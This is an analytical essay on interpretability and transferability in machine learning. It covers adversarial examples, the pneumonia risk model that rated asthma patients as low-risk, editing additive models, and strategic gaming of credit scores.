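Lipton began by comparing models with people, who have "a far richer capacity to generalize" and apply learned skills in unfamiliar situations. Models are also used in unfamiliar situations, which can arise because the world changes, an adversary changes the inputs, or the model's own use changes the world. For example, one model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because they had been getting more aggressive treatment, which they might lose if hospitals relied on the model.

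These situations differ in where the new distribution Q comes from. When the world changes by itself, Q is the same whichever model is in use, so engineers can sometimes collect test data from it in advance. When the model's use changes the world, Q depends on the model, and the relevant outcomes do not exist until someone deploys the model. An adversary picks inputs because the model fails on them, and may do so after testing ends.

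The passage hardly explains how interpretation would help with any of this. Lipton mentions interpretability only once, as the reason the company FICO gave for using logistic regression, a kind of linear model, for its credit scores. He immediately adds that applicants can learn to raise those scores, so his one example of a model chosen for its interpretability is a model that people can game.

Lipton's claim about people also needs qualifying. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review that draws on psychology, laboratory experiments have had limited success in showing that people transfer what they learn from one task to another. A common assumption is that people focus on a problem's superficial features and miss its deeper structure. But most of these experiments change the task, while his examples keep the task and change the conditions. For example, someone who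 can recognise a basketball in a gym can easily tell it from an orange at a greengrocer's.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly in order to make a model err. Given an image x with the correct label y, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ y, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i,

where ε is so small that people do not notice the change. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described such images in 2013.

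A linear model shows how tiny changes can add up. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. Suppose that each value lies between 0 and 1 and has a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker changes every value by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, always in the direction that raises the score. The score then rises by

ε · Σ|wᵢ| = (1/255) × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 5.9.

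Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, so they typically move the score by only about 0.015. Testing on ordinary photographs therefore reveals almost nothing about this weakness. Deep networks are nonlinear, but many are close enough to linear over such short distances for a similar attack to work. The attacker uses δ = ε · sign(∂L/∂x), where the loss L measures the model's error on the correct label.

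Lipton observed that these errors are not overfitting in the usual sense, because the models do well on held-out images. In 2018 he added that the models had not been trained on images altered in these ways, which makes the attack a kind of distribution shift. He wanted models to avoid such errors because people would not make them.

One defence is adversarial training. For each training image, the program searches for the most damaging perturbation within the limit ε, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered image. In symbols, it minimises the average of

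max L(f(x + δ), y), taken over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε.

This defence also affects how readable a network's gradients are. When researchers change an image step by step to raise a network's score for some class, the result is usually a grainy version of the original, but with an adversarially trained network it looks like the class. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the same effect with randomized smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most frequent answer. They took this as support for the hypothesis that all robust classifiers have such gradients, though two defences are a small sample.

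Training a classifier to have perceptually aligned gradients can also make it more robust. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained classifiers directly to have gradients that match human perception, and the classifiers became significantly harder to attack. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) proposes an explanation that starts from how few of the possible arrangements of pixels are realistic images. If a classifier ignores changes that make an image unrealistic, its gradient has to point towards other realistic images, which people can recognise.

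Robust networks are also good starting points for new tasks. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) compared robust and standard networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The robust networks consistently matched or beat the standard ones on 12 classification tasks and on finding and outlining objects, even though they were less accurate on ImageNet.

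This is transfer learning, in which engineers train an existing network further on labelled examples of the new task. *Understanding Knowledge Transferability for Transfer Learning* (2025), a survey, defines transferability as how effectively knowledge from a source task can be reused for a target task, and describes ways to estimate it before, during and after training. Domain generalisation doesn't use those labelled examples, so success at transfer learning is only indirect evidence about domain generalisation.

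These findings are good evidence that readability and transfer can share a cause, since the same change in training improves both, but they do not show that one produces the other. A gradient that looks like a dog may also show people what the network associates with dogs without helping them predict how it will classify the next photograph. Randomized smoothing may help with this, because averaging over noise limits the curvature of the smoothed class probabilities, and Günther and colleagues proved that gradients are informative under a limit of that kind.

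### How later surveys classified transferability

Lipton listed transferability only among the aims of interpretability, and not among the properties of interpretable models.

Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, reviewed about 400 contributions and also began by treating transferability as a goal. Their table lists 50 works with that goal, compared with 9 for trustworthiness and 7 for causality. In some of the 50, researchers wanted to understand a model so that they could reuse it or improve its performance, which is a much broader aim than coping with unfamiliar conditions.

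They then wrote that transferability "should also fall between the resulting properties of an explainable model", although not every transferable model is explainable. This turns transferability from a goal into something close to a requirement, because a model that failed to transfer would fall short as an explainable model. But their definition of explainability requires only details or reasons that make a model's functioning clear to a given audience, so the basketball classifier could satisfy it and still fail at the greengrocer's.

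Barredo Arrieta and colleagues describe more modest benefits. An explanation may help people find the limits within which a model works, and people who understand a model's inner relations may be able to reuse that knowledge on another problem. In both cases, the user gains an ability without the model becoming more accurate.

Vilone and Longo (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, considered about 350 articles and included transferability in a table of notions related to explainability. Citing Lipton, they defined it as "the capacity of a method to transfer prior knowledge to unfamiliar situations". The wording is close to his, but he was talking about people and models, and it is not obvious what they mean by "a method". Elsewhere in the table, they usually use the term for something that produces explanations, as when they define stability as a method's consistency in giving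 similar explanations for similar inputs. They tend to call the predictor a "model" or "learning algorithm". They therefore probably mean that explanation methods should transfer knowledge, which Lipton's passage does not claim.

Their table also mixes Lipton's categories by listing algorithmic transparency, which he considered a property of models, alongside causality and informativeness, which he considered aims. The follow-up article, *Notions of explainability and evaluation approaches for explainable artificial intelligence* (2021), reported that there was still no general consensus on how to define an explanation. Other reviewers kept aims and methods apart. *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (2021) examines what different stakeholder groups want and treats explainability approaches as ways to satisfy them.

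### Four readings of transferability

The literature supports at least four readings. In the table below, f is the model, x is an input from the new setting Q, and y is its correct label. The function g is an explanation that makes its own predictions, such as a surrogate, and h(x) is what a person who has studied the explanation expects the model to output.

| Reading | What has to be true | Quantity to measure in Q |
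|---|---|---|
| A reason for wanting interpretation | Someone wants to understand the model because conditions may change | None |
| Low error in a new setting | The model's outputs are correct | How often f(x) ≠ y |
| An explanation that stays true | The explanation still matches the model | How often f(x) ≠ g(x) |
| An explanation that gives foresight | People can tell what the model will do | How often f(x) ≠ h(x) |

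Only the error rate requires correct labels. Suppose the basketball classifier receives 100 pictures from the greengrocer's, of which 90 contain orange fruit and none contains a basketball. It gets 90 wrong, so the model has failed to transfer. But the explanation "anything orange is a basketball" still matches its output on all 100 pictures, and a person who knows this rule can predict every output.

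An explanation can also be accurate about the original pictures but give people the wrong expectations about new ones. Saliency maps might correctly show that the classifier responds to the area around the ball in each picture from the gym. Someone who studied these maps could easily conclude that the classifier recognises balls and expect it to handle oranges correctly.

Some researchers already apply the word "transferability" to explanations. *On the transferability of local model‐agnostic explanations of machine learning models* analyses how robust LIME and SHAP explanations are and whether they transfer to unseen data. AIhub's *A learning theoretic perspective on local explainability* (2021) describes work that relates the quality of local approximations, such as those LIME produces, to statistical properties of the model. However, an explanation that holds for unseen data might fail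 in a new setting, because the unseen data may come from the same source as the training data.

Measuring foresight requires experiments with people. In *Transferable XAI*, Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026) studied how people carry an explanation from one model to a related one, using linear explanations that give each input a weight. In one pair, the first model predicted diabetes risk and the second predicted heart disease risk. Compared with the diabetes model, the heart disease model gave body mass index a similar influence, age 1.6 times as much, and average blood sugar a weaker effect in the opposite direction. If each year of age adds 0.5 points to the diabetes score, it adds 0.8 to the heart disease score. For a patient 20 years older than average, a user who kept the diabetes weight would add 10 points to the heart disease score instead of the correct 16.

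In interviews with 16 students, Wang and colleagues found that those who had no explanation for the second model tended to apply the weights they had learned from the first. The main experiment on related prediction tasks had 400 online participants and also covered a pair of air pollution models. People who saw how each weight changed from one model to the other recalled the second model's weights better than people who got a separate explanation or none. They also better understood how the two sets of weights were related, although some of the students had found this format complicated.

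The experiment tested a change of model, whereas Lipton was concerned with one model under changed conditions. Accuracy was also measured by comparing participants' estimates with the output of the linear explanation, which only approximates the AI system. The experiment still shows that people may apply an explanation outside the setting where it holds, and that telling them what has changed can help.

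### The argument against counting it

Lipton starts from the premise that people who ask for an interpretation want something the usual scores leave out. This counts against treating low error in a new setting as a form of interpretability, because that error rate is one of the usual scores. Once someone has labelled 500 pictures from the new setting, such as a greengrocer's, anyone can calculate the error rate from the model's predictions and the labels, even if the model is completely opaque.

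Low error under new conditions is neither sufficient nor necessary for transparency. Lipton used people as his example of successful transfer, but he also wrote that they "exhibit none of these forms of transparency". The credit scores show that a model can be fairly transparent and still be vulnerable to changed conditions.

A defender might answer that the labels often do not exist when people have to decide whether to use a model. A hospital can't observe the results of a treatment policy it has not yet adopted, and nobody can label an attack that no one has invented. Inspecting the model may be the only way to anticipate the errors. That is a good reason to want interpretation, but it does not make transferability a form of interpretability. Interpretation would be a source of evidence about transfer, in the way that an X-ray can be evidence that a bone will heal badly.

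This argument does not apply to explanations that match the model or help a person predict what it will do. Predictions and labels alone are not enough to test for either property, because the first test also requires the explanation and the second requires knowing what the person expects the model to do.

### The argument for counting it

The argument in favour comes from the philosophy of science. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward argued that an explanation should let people answer "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". It has to identify relationships that still hold when someone changes the conditions, at least within some range.

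One example is the formula for the period of a pendulum, T = 2π√(L/g), where L is the length of the string and g is the strength of gravity. It implies that a string four times as long doubles the period, and that the period on the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, is about 2.4 times as long as on Earth. A list of measurements from one pendulum in one room may be just as accurate about that pendulum, but we couldn't use it alone to predict either change. But the formula assumes small swings, and when the pendulum starts from horizontal, the true period is about 18% longer than the formula predicts.

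Henk de Regt's *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017) connects understanding with a similar ability. On his account, a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation. A physicist who understands pendulums can tell at once that a longer string means a slower swing. This ability depends on the scientist's skills as well as on the theory, so de Regt's view fits well with the later definitions that make interpretability relative to a user.

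If these philosophers are right, someone who can predict a model's behaviour only on familiar inputs has a limited understanding of it. Predicting its behaviour under changed conditions would then be part of understanding the model, and so part of interpretability. This does not support counting low error as part of interpretability too. A person who understands the basketball classifier can predict its mistakes, just as an engineer who understands a bridge can predict the load at which it will collapse.

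The argument does not specify how large the changes in conditions must be. LIME already tests what the classifier would output if parts of a picture were missing, which is one such change, but the results may not show how it would handle pictures from another source. On Woodward's account, a relationship can be explanatory without holding everywhere, so it would be reasonable to call a model interpretable over a stated range of conditions. The ability to predict a model's outputs may also be insufficient for interpretability, as Barbiero's group argued, since users might have gained it simply by watching the model for a long time.

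### What kind of case would decide

The two arguments are compatible, because one is against counting low error as a form of interpretability and the other is for counting foresight. A useful test case would have to separate low error from foresight, which is harder than it looks. Suppose a model with two possible outputs is right about 180 of 200 pictures from a new setting. A person who knows nothing about the model but can label the pictures correctly will predict 180 of its outputs just by giving the right answers. That is a 90% success rate, but the person has predicted none of the 20 mistakes. Good transfer can therefore make an explanation look better than it is.

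The model's mistakes in the new setting are the most informative cases. Researchers could prepare an explanation using only data from the original setting and give it to one group of people. Another group would see examples of the model's inputs and outputs without the explanation. Both groups would then predict the model's outputs for the new inputs, including those it gets wrong. If the explanation helped people foresee the mistakes, they would have understood the model even though its performance did not transfer. If the model performed well on the new inputs but neither group could tell which ones it would get wrong, its performance would have transferred without people having this kind of understanding.

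The philosophical argument is harder to settle when an explanation works well in the original setting but fails in the new one. Someone following Woodward could say that people had understood the model only within a limited range, while someone with a narrower definition could say that they had understood it fully and that the new setting was a separate problem. Researchers can't determine by experiment which definition is right, but they can show how much the choice matters. If explanations often fail in this way, developers who call a model interpretable without saying under what conditions are giving users a false sense of security.

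## A pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk

Lipton's example of a model whose use would invalidate its own predictions comes from a 1990s project in Pittsburgh. Researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One model contained a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Most of what people now repeat about the case comes from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), in which Caruana, Lou and colleagues found the same pattern with a newer kind of model.

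### What the original papers report

The data described 14,199 adults with pneumonia in 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988, about 11% of whom died. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, fitted eight kinds of model to 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. For each model, they took the patients it rated safest, from 10% to 60% of the test set, and counted how many had died. The eight error rates were always within one percentage point of each other. A neural network, logistic regression and a tree-structured model were among the best. Cooper and colleagues estimated that a study would need about 450,000 patients on average to distinguish logistic regression reliably from one of the other models.

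Caruana and colleagues report a wider gap on a second dataset, where the network had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who had the bad outcome than to a random patient who did not. These figures match those in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), but that study also counted severe complications and some admissions to intensive care as bad outcomes. Its logistic regression scored 0.83 when trained on 800 patients and fell to 0.77 only when trained on all 1,601, possibly because of how the researchers selected its variables. A rule learner scored 0.85, not significantly worse than the network. The network was therefore among the most accurate models, but its lead was smaller than the usual comparison suggests.

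The asthma rule is harder to trace. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the rule learner and includes two of its rules, one about young patients with enough oxygen in their blood and one about very low blood pressure. In that paper and in the 1997 comparison, asthma appears only as an input variable. The evidence for the rule comes from Caruana, a co-author of the 1997 paper, who described it with other colleagues two decades later. Their account is credible, especially since the newer model learned the same pattern from the same patients.

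Nobody seems to have shown that the neural network had learned the pattern. Caruana and colleagues inferred it from the rule, writing that "certainly the neural nets had learned it, too". In the slides for a 2017 talk, *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, Caruana wrote that the network had "probably" learned it.

According to Caruana and colleagues' 2015 account, the team considered the network too risky for a clinical trial and chose logistic regression instead. The logistic regression model had also learned to associate asthma with lower risk, but the team could correct this by changing one weight. They could have repaired the network too, for instance by retraining it without asthma patients, but they were more worried about similar patterns they had not found. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, for example, the network might have learned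 that pregnancy lowers risk.

The team continued to study neural networks. In 2005, Cooper and colleagues, including Caruana, estimated that following a network's advice in American emergency departments might save about $1.5 billion a year. They described the estimate as preliminary and called for experimental validation.

### An additive model with pairwise terms

The newer model is a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input. Caruana and colleagues used a version that also includes some pairs of inputs. If p is the predicted probability of death,

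log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of dying. The constant β₀ sets the baseline, and people can plot each fⱼ as a curve and each fᵢⱼ as a heat map. If all the curves were straight lines and there were no pairwise terms, the model would be ordinary logistic regression. A baseline risk of 10% corresponds to log odds of about −2.2. A term that contributes +1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which raises that risk to about 23%.

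The training procedure builds the curves from many shallow decision trees, then looks for pairs of inputs that help explain what the curves have missed. The pneumonia data had 46 features, and the final model used 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. The model therefore has 56 terms. A doctor can inspect each one separately, so the model comes close to being decomposable in Lipton's sense.

Caruana and colleagues used the same training and test patients as the 1997 study and obtained these scores.

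| Model | AUC on the test patients |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.849 |
| Additive model without pairs | 0.854 |
| Additive model with 10 pairs | 0.858 |

The differences are small, but the transparent model lost no accuracy, as Rudin would expect. Part of its advantage over logistic regression came from the data format. Logistic regression used age and other measurements grouped into ranges that medical experts had chosen, and the additive model's AUC fell by about 0.01 when it used the same ranges. *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) reports similar AUCs on these patients, with 0.853 for an additive model, 0.850 for the boosted-tree method XGBoost and 0.845 for a random forest.

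The asthma term has two values, and the value for patients with asthma is negative. A value of −0.3, for example, would lower a predicted risk of 10% to 7.6%. The terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain are also negative, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients too had received earlier or more aggressive care.

### How a correct prediction can lead to more deaths

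As an invented example, suppose hospitals treat 10,000 pneumonia patients. The 1,000 with asthma all go to intensive care, where 50 of them die (5%). The other 9,000 receive ordinary hospital care, and 990 of them die (11%). An additive model whose only input is asthma learns log odds of death of −2.09 for patients without asthma and adds −0.85 for patients with it. It therefore predicts risks of 11% and 5%, which match the death rates among held-out patients from the same hospitals.

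The hospitals then start sending home everyone whose predicted risk is below 8%. Of the next 10,000 patients, all 1,000 with asthma go home, and 200 (20%) of them die. Total deaths rise from 1,040 to 1,190. The model correctly predicted how asthma patients fared in intensive care, but the hospitals took the prediction as a reason to withhold that care.

More generally, if x stands for a patient's features and t for the treatment,

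P(death | x) = Σ P(t | x) · P(death | x, t), summed over the possible treatments.

The model estimates the left-hand side. Triage changes P(t | x), the chance that such a patient gets each treatment, so the left-hand side changes even if every treatment works as well as before. To decide whether to admit someone, a doctor needs to compare P(death | x, home) with P(death | x, hospital). The Pittsburgh data covered only hospital patients, so it could not be used to estimate P(death | x, home).

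Retraining does not solve the problem. A model fitted to the second group would predict a 20% risk for asthma patients, so hospitals would return them to intensive care. Their death rate would fall to 5%, the next model would rate them as low-risk, and hospitals would send them home again. Each model would be accurate about the patients in its training data.

In a model with dozens of inputs, the asthma term would mostly affect patients near the cutoff. If hospitals admitted everyone with a predicted risk of at least 1%, a term of −0.3 would lower a patient's predicted risk from 1.3% to just under 1%, and the patient would be treated at home instead of admitted. A patient with several other danger signs would still be admitted.

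The researchers knew about the general danger. Ambrosino and colleagues warned that any model learned from these data assumes that low-risk hospital patients would not be at higher risk at home. Cooper and colleagues stated the same assumption in 1997, explaining that it would be unethical to randomly assign severely ill patients to home treatment. Their measurements were also the most abnormal values from a patient's first 48 hours in hospital, some of which a doctor would not yet have when deciding whether to admit the patient. Anyone who knew how the data had been collected could see these problems without looking inside a model, but the asthma rule revealed a particular group of patients who might be harmed.

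In 1997 the team planned to use data on both hospital patients and outpatients to predict outcomes under each kind of treatment. The 2005 study had such data, but its network did not use where patients were treated as an input. The network recommended home treatment for 394 test patients, of whom only five had a bad outcome. But 132 of the 394 had been treated in hospital, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know how these patients would have fared at home. They argued that the network recommended home treatment only for patients at very low risk, which made it more plausible that these patients would have been safe there. This argument is less reassuring for patients whose risk was low because they were in hospital.

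### Whether treatment explains the pattern

In 2016 Lipton stated as fact that the lower risk "owed to the more aggressive treatment these patients received", but in the 2018 version he began the explanation with "Presumably". The revised wording fits the evidence better, because Caruana and colleagues write that asthma patients with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care but give no figures for who received which treatment. In 2017 Caruana added that people with a history of asthma often seek care sooner. Wang and colleagues mention only earlier care, as something researchers "suspect".

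The two explanations have different consequences for triage. If asthma patients survive because of intensive care, they lose the advantage when a hospital sends them home. If they survive because they notice breathing problems early and see a doctor quickly, they would keep at least some of the advantage, because the hospital decides later. Record-keeping may also have contributed, because the database treated a condition as absent if the medical record did not mention it.

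The project did not use the network to decide on admissions, so the extra deaths in the story are a prediction. Rejecting the model was still reasonable, because the most direct way to test that prediction would have been to send asthma patients home.

### What transparency contributed

The additive model was transparent and accurate on test patients, but unfit for deciding whom to admit. Caruana considered it a good model for health insurers, but thought it needed repair before hospitals could use it for admissions. An insurer forecasting deaths under existing care can leave the asthma term as it is. Whether the model is fit for use therefore depends on the decision people want to make with it, and inspecting its terms doesn't reveal what that decision is.

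Doctors could recognise the fault because they already knew that asthma is dangerous for someone with pneumonia. The term shows how asthma changes the prediction but not why. Where doctors have no such knowledge, a transparent model may leave them unsure. The age curve, for example, jumps at 67 and 86 and drops after 100. Caruana and colleagues suggested that retirement might explain the first jump, and that the second might occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently or might be an artefact of the model. They thought the drop after 100 was probably due to overfitting, as the data included very few people that old.

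Even experts with the right knowledge can overlook a fault. Caruana and colleagues note that researchers on the 1990s project had not recognised the patterns for chronic lung disease and chest pain, although they had produced transparent models. The rule-based models in the 1997 study each contained between 90 and 427 rules, so a doctor could easily have missed one.

A term with the wrong sign is also easier to notice than one with the wrong size. Suppose a heart condition triples the odds of death for patients at home, but raises them only 1.5 times for patients in hospital because they get extra care. A model trained on hospital patients would learn a positive term. Doctors would expect that sign, so they would probably accept the term, even though the model would underestimate the danger of sending these patients home.

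The case supports a limited version of the claim that understanding a model helps people foresee its failures. Doctors could tell from the asthma term that the model would rate asthma patients as lower-risk in any hospital that used it, but they needed medical knowledge to recognize that this would be a mistake.

### Editing the model

Caruana and colleagues proposed that users either set the asthma term to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes how a physician and several researchers used an editing program, GAM Changer, to set the term to zero. They called this a conservative edit, since asthma patients might really be at higher risk than average, and said further experiments were needed.

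In the invented example, setting the asthma term to zero raises the predicted risk for asthma patients from 5% to about 10%, which is enough to get them admitted. Their risk at home is 20%, so the edited prediction is still too low. The hospital data do not show how much higher it should be.

Deleting asthma from the inputs before training might seem equivalent, but it can hide the problem. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 asthma patients wheeze, as do 450 of the 9,000 others, and that wheezing makes no difference to the risk within either group. A model that is given only wheezing as an input will predict a risk of

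(800 × 5% + 450 × 11%) / 1,250 ≈ 7.2%

for patients who wheeze and about 10.9% for the rest. Under the 8% rule, hospitals would send home most of the asthma patients and also the 450 other people who wheeze. A model trained with both inputs would assign the whole effect to asthma, where an editor could remove it. This is a good reason for the advice in Caruana's slides: "Must keep potentially offending features in model!"

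In real data, correlated inputs can share an effect, so part of the effect of asthma care might remain in the terms for wheezing or chronic lung disease. Another input counts how many of ten conditions, including asthma, a patient has. An effect can also move from a single term into a pairwise one without changing any prediction. The training procedure is designed to keep effects in the single terms, but someone editing the model carefully would still check both.

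Setting one term to zero also leaves all the other terms as they were fitted to the hospital data. The edit removes one known fault, but the model still estimates the risk of dying in hospital.

Test data collected under the old conditions cannot show whether an edit has made the model safer. In the session with the physician, the team also raised the predicted risk for people over 100 to match that of slightly younger patients, because the physician did not want the model to deprive the oldest patients of care. Accuracy fell by 0.0004. Among the 28 patients affected, the edited model wrongly predicted death for two survivors whom the original had classified correctly. These figures measure the loss of accuracy under the old treatment, but not any lives the edit might save under a new admission policy.

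Editing also gives the editor considerable power. *Interpretability, Then What?* reports a study in which seven data scientists used the program on a model of loan repayment. The model gave lower scores to applicants with almost no debt. Five participants thought this made sense, perhaps because such people have little experience with loans, but two of the five changed it anyway. One of them warned, "Anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want".

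In 1997 Cooper and colleagues suggested a trial that could properly test an edited model. Researchers would randomly assign clinicians to work with or without its predictions, then compare how many patients each group treated at home and how those patients fared. Unlike a test on old records, the trial would include the model's effects on treatment. The same trial would work equally well for a neural network, although doctors might reasonably want to inspect a model's terms before taking part.

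## Credit scores that applicants can learn to raise

In the pneumonia case, hospitals would have changed the conditions by acting on the model's predictions. With credit scores, applicants change their own data to get a better rating. A transparent model can make this easier because it shows applicants what to change, just as it helps doctors find faults.

Lipton's example of a model chosen for its interpretability is FICO's logistic regression. The model's features include the average age of an applicant's accounts, the ratio of debt to credit limit, the number of late payments and the number of accounts in good standing. FICO divides each feature's values into ranges, and the model adds a fixed amount to the log odds of repayment for each range. Applicants who know where the ranges begin and end therefore know which small changes will raise their score.

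Someone who owes $2,500 on a card with a $5,000 limit has a debt ratio of 50%. If the bank raises the limit to $6,250 and the debt stays the same, the ratio falls to 40%. Lipton also mentions opening new accounts, and notes that FICO and the credit bureau Experian acknowledge that people can manipulate their scores.

The two versions of Lipton's essay differ on what such steps achieve. In 2016 he wrote that they "do not fundamentally change one's underlying ability to pay a debt", but in 2018 he wrote that they "may fundamentally change" it. Both versions conclude that gaming may invalidate the score's predictive power. That conclusion follows more naturally from the earlier wording, so "may" could be a slip for "may not". But the later wording is true of some steps. The same borrower could also reach a ratio of 40% by paying off $500, and would then have less debt to repay.

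### How a published threshold loses accuracy

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this behaviour as a game. A lender publishes a rule f, which outputs +1 for acceptance and −1 for refusal. An applicant with features x then switches to the features

Δ(x) = the y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y),

where c(x, y) is the cost of changing x into y. Acceptance is worth 2 more than refusal, so a refused applicant makes a change only if it leads to acceptance and costs less than 2. The lender wants f(Δ(x)) to be the right decision for the original x. The game therefore assumes that the change has no effect on whether the applicant repays.

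Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, and the share of their credit limit they leave unused is spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Those above 60% will repay and the rest will default. While applicants don't know the rule, a threshold of 60% gets every decision right. Each applicant is willing to raise their unused share by up to 20 points to get approved. When the lender publishes the threshold, the 200 applicants between 40% and 60% get their credit limits raised just enough to pass. They all still default, so accuracy falls to 80%.

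The lender can respond by moving the threshold to 80%. Everyone who started above 60% can reach it and nobody else can, so every decision is right again. But the 200 reliable borrowers who started between 60% and 80% now have to pay for a change that makes them no more reliable. It costs them 1 on average, half of what acceptance is worth.

This response works perfectly only because all applicants face the same costs. If half of them cannot get their limits raised at all, a published threshold T between 60 and 80 leads to

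5(80 − T) + 5(T − 60) = 100

wrong decisions. The first term counts defaulters who can reach the threshold, and the second counts reliable borrowers who can't. Accuracy is 90% wherever the lender puts T in this range, and lower outside it.

Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to choose a nearly optimal rule when the cost of a change is a value for the new features minus a value for the old ones, or zero if the result is negative. For costs in general, they proved that even finding a good approximation is NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist.

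They tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from the Brazilian social network Apontador, half of them spam. Their cost function treated changing the number of words as easy for spammers and removing a web address as hard, because removing it might defeat the purpose of the message. When they simulated gaming, the method beat a standard classifier, even with little gaming and a partly wrong cost function. They did not observe spammers responding to a published rule.

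### Features that cause repayment

A lender can avoid this loss by using features that applicants can improve only by becoming more likely to repay. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, distinguished gaming, which changes the prediction but not the outcome, from improvement, which changes both. They measured the improvement that a rule f encourages as

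I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y],

where Y is the outcome, such as repayment, and E is the average over the population. Suppose that the 200 applicants between 40% and 60% could reach the threshold only by doing something that made them repay. The lender could then publish the 60% threshold and still get all 1,000 decisions right.

Researchers have to decide which category each credit feature belongs in. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) counts on-time repayment and credit-builder loans as genuine improvement, and renting a place on someone else's account as manipulation. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) treats the share of a credit limit in use and the number of open credit lines as non-causal. Treating the share in use this way is a simplification, because the share depends on both the limit and the debt.

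Miller and colleagues showed that even a rule based entirely on a non-causal feature can encourage improvement. In their example, X causes Y, Y causes Z, and the rule rewards only Z. Changing X by a and Z by b costs

½(C₁₁a² + 2C₁₂ab + C₂₂b²), with C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂² = 1.

The best response raises X by −C₁₂, and Y rises by the same amount. If C₁₂ is −0.5, for example, changing X and Z together takes less effort than changing them separately, and the average outcome improves by 0.5. A debt ratio could work similarly if borrowers found it easier to pay off $500 than to persuade a bank to raise their limit.

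To design a credit score that encourages applicants to improve, a lender needs to know what causes repayment and how much money or effort each change would take. The weights of a logistic regression don't show either. Miller and colleagues proved that designing rules that encourage improvement is at least as hard as discovering the causal relationships among the variables.

Dropping a feature that people can game may also make a score less accurate for some of them. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026) describe a case from American credit scoring in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*. People can be "authorized users" of a credit card without being liable for its charges, and scoring models have traditionally treated these accounts like the applicant's own. Credit repair companies charged between $1,000 and $2,000 to add a customer to a stranger's old, well-maintained account. The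 customer never received a card and repaid debts no more reliably than before, but the account's good history entered their credit record. Kenneth Brevoort and two co-authors estimated that adding one such account would move 28% of subprime borrowers into a higher credit-quality segment.

In 2007 FICO announced that its next model would ignore authorized-user accounts. But the law requires lenders to consider accounts that applicants share with a spouse, and credit records do not show which authorized users are spouses. After warnings that the change might be illegal, FICO gave these accounts less weight instead of ignoring them. Brevoort and his co-authors found that excluding the accounts made no statistically detectable difference to overall accuracy, but significantly reduced accuracy for applicants with two or fewer accounts of their own.

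Kühne and colleagues also showed that lenders can safely use a consequence of the outcome as a feature if applicants cannot manipulate it. They proved that, for two common kinds of applicant goal, a suitable set of features including such consequences predicts at least as well after gaming as the direct causes alone. The relationship between these features and the outcome stays the same when applicants respond, but the error rate may change because applicants may move into a range where the outcome is harder to predict.

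Applicants may also move out of a range where cases are ambiguous. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) shows that a classifier based on causes can achieve the lowest possible loss if the ambiguous cases lie within a limited range and people are willing to change enough to leave it.

### When secrecy costs accuracy

Lenders have reason to keep their rules secret. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026) reports that staff at Kenyan digital lenders worried about borrowers who "game your system" to get higher credit limits. But Hardt and colleagues warned that secrecy is not a robust solution, because information leaks out, and outsiders can learn about a rule from its decisions. In Germany, a crowdsourced project collected people's data to reverse-engineer the credit bureau SCHUFA's secret score.

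Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, studied lenders that prepare for gaming but also hide the rule. If f is the lender's rule and f̂ is the applicants' estimate of it, the "price of opacity" is

err(f, f̂) − err(f, f),

the error rate when applicants respond to their estimate minus the error rate when they know the rule.

In the original example, where everyone can move by up to 20 points, suppose the lender keeps its threshold of 80% secret and applicants believe it is 75%. Those between 55% and 75% move up to 75%, and those between 75% and 80% think they have already passed. The lender refuses them all, including 200 reliable borrowers, so accuracy falls from 100% to 80%. Only 50 of the original applicants score between the two thresholds, but the mistake affects four times as many because so many aim for the wrong one. If applicants believe the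 threshold is 85%, the lender wrongly refuses only the 50 who start between 60% and 65% and think acceptance is out of reach.

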